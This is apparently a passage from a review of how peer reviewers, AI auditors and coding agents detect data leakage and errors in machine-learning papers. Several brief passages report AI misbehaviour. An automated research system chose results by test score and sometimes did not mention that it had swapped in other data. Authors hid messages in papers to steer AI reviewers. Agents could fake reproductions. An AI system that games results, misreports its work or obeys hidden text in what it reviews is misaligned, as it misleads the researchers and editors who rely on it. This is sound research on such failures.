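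A low count doesn't prove that a reviewer overlooked the other errors, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing eight more. But this explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and they found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

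Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers had an independent 29% chance of noticing a given error, at least one of them would notice it 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some errors are hard for anyone to notice.

The trial's main purpose was to test whether training helps. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-taught package, and a control group got nothing. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two trained groups afterwards found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, reports a smaller difference (3.25 errors against 2.7) and rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

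Two of those ten trials tested emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist. The emails had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods. Reviewers may therefore be unlikely to enforce a checklist for leakage, although REFORMS and the model info sheet depend more on what authors write.

These results don't give a detection rate for leakage, because the planted errors concerned medical research and reviewers could find them in the manuscripts. The leak in the hit-song study was also visible in the paper, but the pooled imputation in the civil war study was only in the code. Getting a comparable figure for machine learning would require planting both kinds of leak in papers and sending them to human reviewers. The closest experiment described so far in this literature used a language model as the reviewer.

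### An AI auditor with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). These systems take a problem description, propose a method, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. Papers produced this way, with varying amounts of human help, have passed review at conference workshops and at the main ACL conference in 2025.

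To rule out contamination, the researchers invented a task in which a model must classify sequences of coloured shapes by whether they satisfy a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

They then looked for leakage by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70% on these labels, so a much higher score would be suspicious. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the data with its own or used only a sample, rather than training on the test set, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

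A more serious problem was how the systems chose which result to report. Both run several experiments, score them and keep the best, and they can see the test results when they choose. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and tuning results now had the worst test score. After the swap, the share of cases in which The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and tuning results rose from 0% to 49%. For Agent Laboratory, it rose from 1% to 10%. This is leakage through model selection, and a reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell how many others the system ran.

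The researchers next tested whether an auditor could detect such flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, followed written rules on what to look for and answered yes or no on whether each project had the flaw. It saw only the paper in one condition, and the paper plus the code and logs of the whole research process in the other.

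| Flaw | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

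Half the projects were flawed, so an auditor who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Gemini was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code.

Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Chance is harder to define for F1. An auditor that answered "yes" every time would also be right about half the projects, but would score an F1 of 0.67 because it would miss nothing. The increase to 0.75 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the percentage of right answers is a better guide.

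The poor result on detecting leakage from the paper alone was probably unavoidable. Neither system had leaked test data by itself, so Luo and colleagues created the leaky projects by hand, changing the code to include the test set in the training set and altering the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, nothing in them distinguished a leaky project from a sound one, and no reader could have done better than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real leaks a careful reader could find from signs in the text, the way Fazekas and Kovács found leakage in the preterm-birth scores.

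The 83% is also hard to generalise, because adding the whole test set to the training data is about as blatant as a leak can be. The auditor improved less at detecting when results had been chosen by test score, a flaw that the systems produced on their own. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70% for that flaw, compared with 45.5% to 80% for leakage. Even with logs and code, about 70% of the auditor's leakage warnings would be false alarms if one project in ten had a leak.

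The papers in this experiment were AI-written, and an automated system can log every step it takes, while human researchers often delete failed runs or never record them. The auditor was also an AI, a fairly small model from 2025. A stronger model would probably use the logs better, but a human reviewer with an hour to spare might not do as well as this auditor did. Luo and colleagues want conferences to require logs and code, but they limit this recommendation to AI-generated research.

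### Errors that are in the text

AI reviewers can do much better when the paper itself contains the error, but their detection rates vary widely between systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers and 177 in astrophysics papers. On the machine-learning papers, the two best systems each caught 91% of the numerical errors and 84% of the errors in a general category. Two open-weight models that their developers had tuned to review machine-learning papers caught only 1.7% and 2.8% of all the errors in these papers.

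Tools help with some kinds of error. Claude Code, an AI agent, found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running short scripts to recheck the numbers. But the strongest systems still missed 27% to 43% of the subtlest errors.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI review system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

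Seven is a small number, but the pattern is worrying for leakage because leaky papers often look incomplete rather than wrong, and a reviewer has to know what should be in a paper to notice that it is missing. The gesture-recognition paper didn't state whether the same people appeared in both sets, and Muchlinski and colleagues didn't report the missing values in their test set.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have done well, and such a system is plausible. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four language models to review 200 articles from journals such as Nature, Science and Cell. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them.

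Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found 17.0% to 60.5% of these flaws. Hamroun reads the harsh verdicts on the original articles as false alarms. That is only partly fair, since good journals often demand major revisions before accepting a paper, and a published article can still have real flaws. But a model that recommends revision for every paper doesn't help an editor decide which ones need it.

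These figures are hard to compare with the 29% that BMJ reviewers found in their first test paper, because the errors and the fields are different and the BMJ reviewers were writing ordinary reviews. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) mentions a more direct comparison by Brian and colleagues, who planted errors in reports of clinical trials and checked whether AI or human reviewers found more. Li accepts that spotting errors is a strength of AI, but argues that this kind of test has little in common with normal review in the life sciences, where authors must answer every comment. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 comments on a single paper.

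All these tests also assume that authors aren't trying to fool the reviewer. Luo and colleagues cite a report that researchers have hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, and a demonstration that this works quite well.

### Mistakes in 2,500 published papers

Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make by accident. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for real mistakes in papers that had passed review. They sampled 1,600 papers from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR).

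Their checker used OpenAI's GPT-5 in two steps. One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as an invalid step in a proof or a number in the text that contradicts a table. Another copy checked the list, removed items it judged to be false and marked the ones that might be substantive.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Most are minor. Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake substantive if it could change some of a paper's results, alter how readers interpret the findings or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. This definition excludes wrong cross-references and harmless typos in formulas, but it is still quite broad. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the papers from ICLR, 30.8% from NeurIPS and 36.0% from TMLR.

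To find out how often the checker was right, the researchers randomly chose 60 papers in which it had flagged at least one substantive mistake, and examined all 316 reported mistakes themselves. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Of those 263, the researchers considered 86 substantive and the checker had marked 76 as substantive, with 62 on both lists. The check is useful but not independent, since the researchers were judging their own system. The 83.2% also might not hold for other papers, because papers with a substantive flag may be atypical.

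The researchers also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of the errors. If it also catches 60% of real mistakes, and if 83.2% of its reports are correct across all papers, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). Both assumptions are shaky, but the average of 4.66 reported mistakes per paper is more likely to be too low than too high.

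One of the mistakes was in an ICLR 2018 paper, which described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs of texts instead of about 0.3 million. The reviewers had this figure, but they could only have spotted the error by knowing the dataset or looking it up. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training data.

The average number of mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. The increase could have happened without reviewers becoming less careful, since authors may have submitted papers with more mistakes or introduced some while preparing the final version after review.

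The study has no figure for leakage. Bianchi and colleagues told the checker not to comment on choices of experimental design, and 54% of the mistakes it reported were in mathematics. The study does establish that papers regularly pass review with mistakes that a reader could verify from the text. Reviewers who miss those are unlikely to be reliable at finding a leak that is barely evident from the text.

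### Forty-five scientists judge the reviews

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 expert scientists individually rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, which took 469 hours. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were given the pre-review manuscripts.

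The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
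| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the right-hand column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is too large to attribute to chance. A criticism counts as correct if an expert judged it so. When two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on whether it was important only 60% of the time.

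The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. This limit could have favoured the AI reviewers by letting them leave out their weakest criticisms, but a later test suggests that it made little difference. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from five to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4, its share of good criticisms hardly changed (94% and 95%). An AI judged those criticisms, so the result is not conclusive.

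These AI reviewers could open the papers' code, which 74% of the papers had, while the earlier auditor saw only a PDF. Kim and colleagues report that by reading the code, the reviewers found bugs, data leakage and differences between the described and implemented methods, none of which the manuscript alone revealed. The scientists praised this ability in 28 comments.

In one example, GPT-5.2 compared the formulas in a physics paper with the paper's code, which no other reviewer had done, and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes too long.

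This evidence, from human-written papers with errors that nobody had planted, supports Luo and colleagues' result. But it doesn't give a detection rate for the AI reviewers, because nobody knows how many leaks the 82 papers contained.

The scientists complained about the AI reviewers more often than they praised them. In 37 comments, they pointed out that an AI had called something missing that the authors had included. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised a study of future air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the authors describe the correction and give the equation. Kim and colleagues think that the models lose track of details when they have to read many files. A reviewer looking for leakage could easily make the same mistake by overlooking a line in the supplement where the authors say they split the data by patient.

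The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper lacked the details needed to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the scientist explained that CERN keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to share them. These complaints don't all count against the AI, because the pooled imputation in the civil war study also followed its field's normal practice.

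### Agreeing with reviewers and being right

Researchers often evaluate AI reviewers by how well they match human ones, which measures agreement rather than correctness. If the two reviewers of the hit-song study overlooked its leak, an AI reviewer that pointed it out would get no credit in a test that counts only matches with human criticisms.

In Kim and colleagues' study, about 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists who rated the criticisms judged 82% of these to be correct, compared with 84% of those that a human had also made. Agreement with a human was therefore almost no guide to whether an AI criticism was correct. The criticisms that only an AI made were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (58% against 64%).

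The AI reviewers also missed many of the points that human reviewers made. Together, the three models raised 46% of the human reviewers' points, and 59% of those that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported. But human reviewers miss each other's points too. On average, one human reviewer raised 26% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer raised 27%.

GPT-5.4 scored very differently on the two measures. Limited to five criticisms, it made good ones 94% of the time, but it matched only 27% of the good human ones. With a limit of 15, it matched 42%, so the limit caused much of its apparent failure to spot problems.

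Adding more AI reviewers is less useful than adding more people. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. This may be partly because the AI reviewers concentrated on fewer points. Even so, the overlap means that three AI reviewers who agree that a split is sound provide weaker evidence than three independent people would. Combining models can still help. In Litvak's results, all the systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one alone, but combining them also adds together their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

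Overall ratings are an even weaker guide to correctness. For 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. On a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a single human, so it was better than a human reviewer at predicting other reviewers' opinions. But if an inflated score led all those reviewers to rate a paper highly, a model that predicted their opinions accurately would rate it highly too.

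Asking people which review they prefer has similar problems. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li objects to their using ChatGPT to compare the human reviews with those of Claude Opus, because AI models tend to think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors, but Li doubts that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can judge the scientific depth of a review.

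King and Worthington cite two comparisons of human and AI reviews, with conflicting results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. Neither comparison measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

AI and human reviewers also look in different places. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) covers 2,000 papers from four conferences on language technology and machine learning. The newest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The researchers consider this a bias, because many of the criticisms concern technical details that aren't central to a paper's contribution. But attention to the appendix could help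 detect leakage, since details of a data split can end up there, as some of the sample sizes in the ChatGPT papers did.

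## Rerunning accepted papers: ICML, MLSys and STAI-X in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that write and run code took over much of the work of repeating published experiments. Volunteers used them on more than 2,000 papers accepted by ICML, and two smaller conferences, MLSys and STAI-X, used them to check authors' code. A rerun can show that a paper's numbers come from its code. It is much weaker evidence that the numbers support the paper's claims, because an experiment with data leakage gives the same inflated score every time someone runs it.

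### Nineteen days of ICML papers

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants picked an accepted paper, had a coding agent test its main claims one by one, and published a logbook of the experiments, results and failures. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 extracted claims:

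| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

The rows overlap because a paper can have both verified and falsified claims. The 51% reflects a lenient standard, since a paper counted if it had one verified claim, however minor.

A language model judged the logbooks. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well agents reproduce papers, reports that the organisers told the model not to trust an agent's assessment of its own work. Under Hugging Face's published rules (2026), participants got two points for each claim they fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale or scope, and nothing otherwise.

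These verdicts depended on the evidence in each logbook, so the same claim could be both verified and falsified. In a reply to ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, another user recounted the public records and found 405 such claims in 240 papers. For one of them, a mathematical result that was supposed to hold up to and including the value 2/3, the judge accepted two conflicting logbooks. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested values up to 0.5, where it held, and blamed a failure at 0.66 on slow convergence.

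ProCreations had 352 logbooks on the leaderboard, more than 18 for each day of the event. Nobody could have closely examined the data splits in that many papers.

### What a small run can establish

Many experiments were too expensive to repeat in full. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed a smaller setup if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, provided the logbook labelled it as a toy.

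A small run can show that the code works and sometimes that an effect goes in the reported direction. It can also expose a gross error, such as a program that calculates the wrong quantity. It can't determine how large an effect is at full scale, and it can miss problems that take time to appear, such as the late-emerging counterexamples that Abid says short experiments had missed.

Some toy runs had little to do with the paper being reproduced. In the logbook *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant measured whether a model solves more problems when it gets several attempts. The participant considered this a faithful stand-in for claims about reasoning, coverage and inference cost, and expected one point for each of four claims.

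Other participants ran no model. In one *Falsification logbook*, a participant declared all six claims of a paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own numbers. For example, the paper reports a drop of 45% between two difficulty levels, but the participant calculated 35% from its data. This kind of check is legitimate, and a similar one exposed the oversampled test data in the preterm-birth study. But a wrong percentage in the text doesn't show that anything was wrong with the experiment.

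Participants could also replace a closed model with a similar open one and get full marks, as long as the model was not the paper's contribution. This saves money but makes the rerun useless for detecting contamination in the original model, because the replacement may have memorised the same benchmark or none of it.

Agents sometimes wrongly faulted a paper. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one refutation after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. An agent that compares only the numbers would see a thousandfold difference between 1.5 seconds and 1,500 milliseconds, which are the same duration.

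Salunkhe and colleagues write that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Claims wrongly marked as verified probably got less scrutiny, and a leak is more likely to cause a wrong verification than a wrong falsification.

### The errors that participants confirmed

Abid's examples of confirmed problems are:

- a flawed theorem about robustness
- the late counterexamples
- a mismatch between the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) in a paper's theory and the one in its code
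- an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, which are filler that makes texts equally long.

Some of the authors had confirmed the findings and begun corrections.

None of these problems is data leakage or benchmark contamination. A participant may have noticed a leak in one of the 6,816 logbooks, but the confirmed examples include no such case. The guide gave agents steps for identifying a paper's claims, running experiments and recording the results, but none for checking whether training and test data overlapped.

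A separate project focused on the 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed reproductions of 105 of them. Only 34 had more than 40% of their claims reproduced, and eight had more than 80%. These figures come from *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

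Common problems included code that wouldn't run, missing files, incomplete instructions and results that didn't match, so the low scores don't mean that most of the claims were false. Some papers depended on public models that had since gone offline. The article puts the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900 per paper, with 17 papers above $100,000. Agents have reduced the human work, but a thorough rerun can still cost far more than a volunteer reviewer could pay.

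### A leaky experiment reproduces perfectly

A rerun can reproduce a number without validating it, which would require showing that the number measures what the paper claims.

Suppose the earlier hospital dataset, with five scans from each of 2,000 patients, was split by assigning individual scans at random to the training and test sets. The researchers report 94% accuracy, but the model would get only 82% on new patients. An agent downloads the data and code, fixes an outdated software package and trains the model again. The code specifies the random seed, so the agent gets the same split and the same 94% score.

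A more careful agent might try a different seed and get 93.7% or 94.2%, because almost every test scan would still have another scan of the same patient in the training set. Both agents would report success, and either run could earn two points under the ICML event's rules. Somebody would have to put all of each patient's scans in the same set to get the 82%.

Kapoor and Narayanan reran the leaky code and got almost exactly the published numbers for three of the four faulty civil war papers.

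If code chooses a model by its test score, rerunning it likewise repeats the error. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) audits code for graph-level anomaly detection, which means finding unusual networks, such as odd molecules, in a collection. It covers a benchmark called UB-GOLD, nine recent methods and five other code bases, and identifies where programs use test labels to select a model. The audit does not establish that the published scores came from those parts of the code, but anyone who runs those parts will select a model by its test score.

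Rerunning with new random numbers doesn't remove this bias either. If another hundred guessing models took the earlier yes-or-no test, a different model would win with a score of about 62, and the rerun would seem to confirm the result.

Contamination is equally stable across reruns because whatever the model memorised stays in its weights. Rerunning Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 tests it again on problems that were in its training data.

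### Checks before publication

STAI-X required its accepted papers to pass a reproducibility check before publication, and a paper with an unresolved problem could not appear in the proceedings. Dong and colleagues ran the checks on 36 papers with 133 experimental results (74 figures and 59 tables):

1. For each figure or table, the authors named the script and command that produced it, the expected output and running time, and how much of the result others could reproduce.
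2. An agent found the code, ran what it could within 30 minutes per result and compared the output with the paper. People compared the figures.
3. A separate agent decided whether the authors needed to fix or explain anything, taking into account the limitations they had declared.
4. Human reviewers approved each request before the authors saw it. After the authors responded, an agent checked their changes and the reviewers decided whether to close the issue.

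A check counted as successful if the code produced new numbers or plots, even if the experiment was scaled down or the results didn't match the paper.

| Outcome of the check | No action needed | Authors had to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Successful | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Total | 113 | 20 | 133 |

Most failures therefore gave no reason to ask the authors for changes. For example, an experiment that takes five hours can't finish in 30 minutes, and authors may be unable to share private data. Limits on time or resources prevented full reproduction of 68 results (not the same 68 as in the table). In the three successful checks that led to requests, the outputs were incomplete or didn't match the paper.

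The 20 issues concerned ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The rest were faulty code, crashes and missing data. Dong and colleagues report no leaks. A leaky table that reproduced correctly would most likely have been counted among the 45 results that worked and needed no action.

The reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, although not all the results had been reproduced. The agent recommended closing nine after running the code successfully. It recommended closing another six after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, although it could not reproduce the results in full. Human reviewers settled the remaining five, three of them after further explanation from the authors.

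To test how the authors' instructions affected the agent, Dong and colleagues also repeated the audit of these ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent flagged 58% of results for action with the completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Some of this reduction was desirable because authors had explained limitations that were not errors.

But the instructions could also lead an agent to miss a problem. For one paper, the instructions were to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents with the completed checklist did this. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the supplied datasets and the code that had generated them. It could reproduce the table, and it also found that this code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

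Researchers usually split and prepare their data long before they make the final table, so an agent that starts from saved predictions doesn't rerun those steps and can also miss leakage in them. This needn't mean the researchers are hiding anything, since starting near the end is often the shortest way to reproduce a table.

MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, used a similar process in 2026. An agent reported problems, the authors fixed or explained them, and the agent checked their responses. Dong and colleagues, citing an account by Juncheng Yang, add that for some papers the agent examined training logs from the authors instead of repeating the training. Such logs may show how the researchers chose a model, but they help detect a faulty split only if they record which examples went into each set.

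### How often agents succeed

Salunkhe and colleagues built the RECLAIM benchmark from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, from the experiment that supported the main claim and needed the least computing. They then gave each of four agents one attempt per paper, with enough computing time for the experiment.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
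|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so they usually ended because the agent gave up or finished early. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

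The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. A failure by an agent like these is weak evidence against a paper, because even the best agent failed on 20 of the 34 papers in the top row, whose files Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed were available.

Repeated audits can also produce different findings. In the three STAI-X repeats with completed checklists, the agent flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results for action. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for software-engineering conferences. According to Dong and colleagues, that agent's conclusions also varied between runs.

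RECLAIM has a good safeguard against agents that fake a reproduction. A language model traces each reported number to the run that produced it, and an agent that merely copies the number from the paper scores zero. Three people graded the same attempts and mostly agreed with the model's grades on which results had been reproduced (F1 of 0.82).

This grader also checks the data split, but only against the experiment described in the paper. Suppose an agent working on the hospital study noticed the overlap and divided the scans by patient. Its score of 82% would miss the target of 94%, and the benchmark would probably record a failure. An agent that kept the leak would pass. That is reasonable for a reproduction benchmark, but an agent trained to do well on it would learn to preserve leaks.

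Assessing whether a paper is reproducible from its text has the same limitation, because a paper can clearly describe an experiment that has data leakage, as the hit-song study did. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether a paper describes its data, methods and results well enough for someone to rebuild the experiment. The judgements were right 61% of the time on three sets of papers.

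### Turning a rerun into a test for leakage

Once an agent has a working rerun, it can change the experiment, and reading the code first can show which change to make. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used agents to compare 87 papers with their code. The agents reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the paper and the code, but also serious methodological problems. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect. This shows that the reports were usually right, but the agents may still have missed most of the errors.

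If the suspected flaw is in the split, the agent needs to split the data again and retrain the model. In the hospital example, it would put all of each patient's scans in the same set. With 400 patients in the test set, the margin of error would be at most about four percentage points, so a drop from 94% to 82% would be clear evidence of a problem.

The new split must also come before any step that combines information from different records. Splitting the filled-in civil war data again would not have removed the leakage, because the program had already used the outcomes to fill in the features. The agent would have to go back to the raw data, split them and then fill in the missing values. If the researchers had selected their model by its test score, the agent would also need a separate tuning set for selecting the model.

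A duplicate search can find overlap that patient codes don't reveal, such as the same scan filed under two codes. This doesn't always require retraining, because the agent can remove the copied scans from the test set and recalculate the score from the model's existing answers if enough other scans remain.

For language models, the search also has to find items that mean the same thing in different words, such as a maths problem with a new story but the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls these "semantic duplicates" and treats gains from training on them as a form of shallow generalisation. The search requires the training data, so it is impossible for closed models.

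Fresh test data are the best option for those models, and they can expose a leak even if nobody knows how it happened. But a lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the questions may be harder. Testing another model that is known not to have seen the old questions helps show how much harder they are. Suppose the suspect model falls from 67% on the old test to 57% on the new one, while the clean model falls from 64% to 61%. The new questions explain about three points of the suspect model's ten-point drop, and the other seven may be due to contamination.

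That estimate needs a large test. With 200 new questions, the margin of error for each score is about seven points, as large as the suspected inflation. With 1,000 questions it is about three points, but the comparison has a larger margin of error than any single score because it combines four of them. The two models may also differ in how well they handle the new style of question.

Some leaks pass all three checks. A model that predicts high blood pressure from patients' use of blood-pressure drugs will do well on any split, even if the data contain no duplicates. It will also do well on patients from another hospital if their records list the same drugs. Catching this leak takes medical knowledge.

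Researchers who run these extra experiments can now publish them at NeurIPS. ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces an official track for papers that rerun published work and test whether its findings hold more generally. The track accepted 16 papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December.
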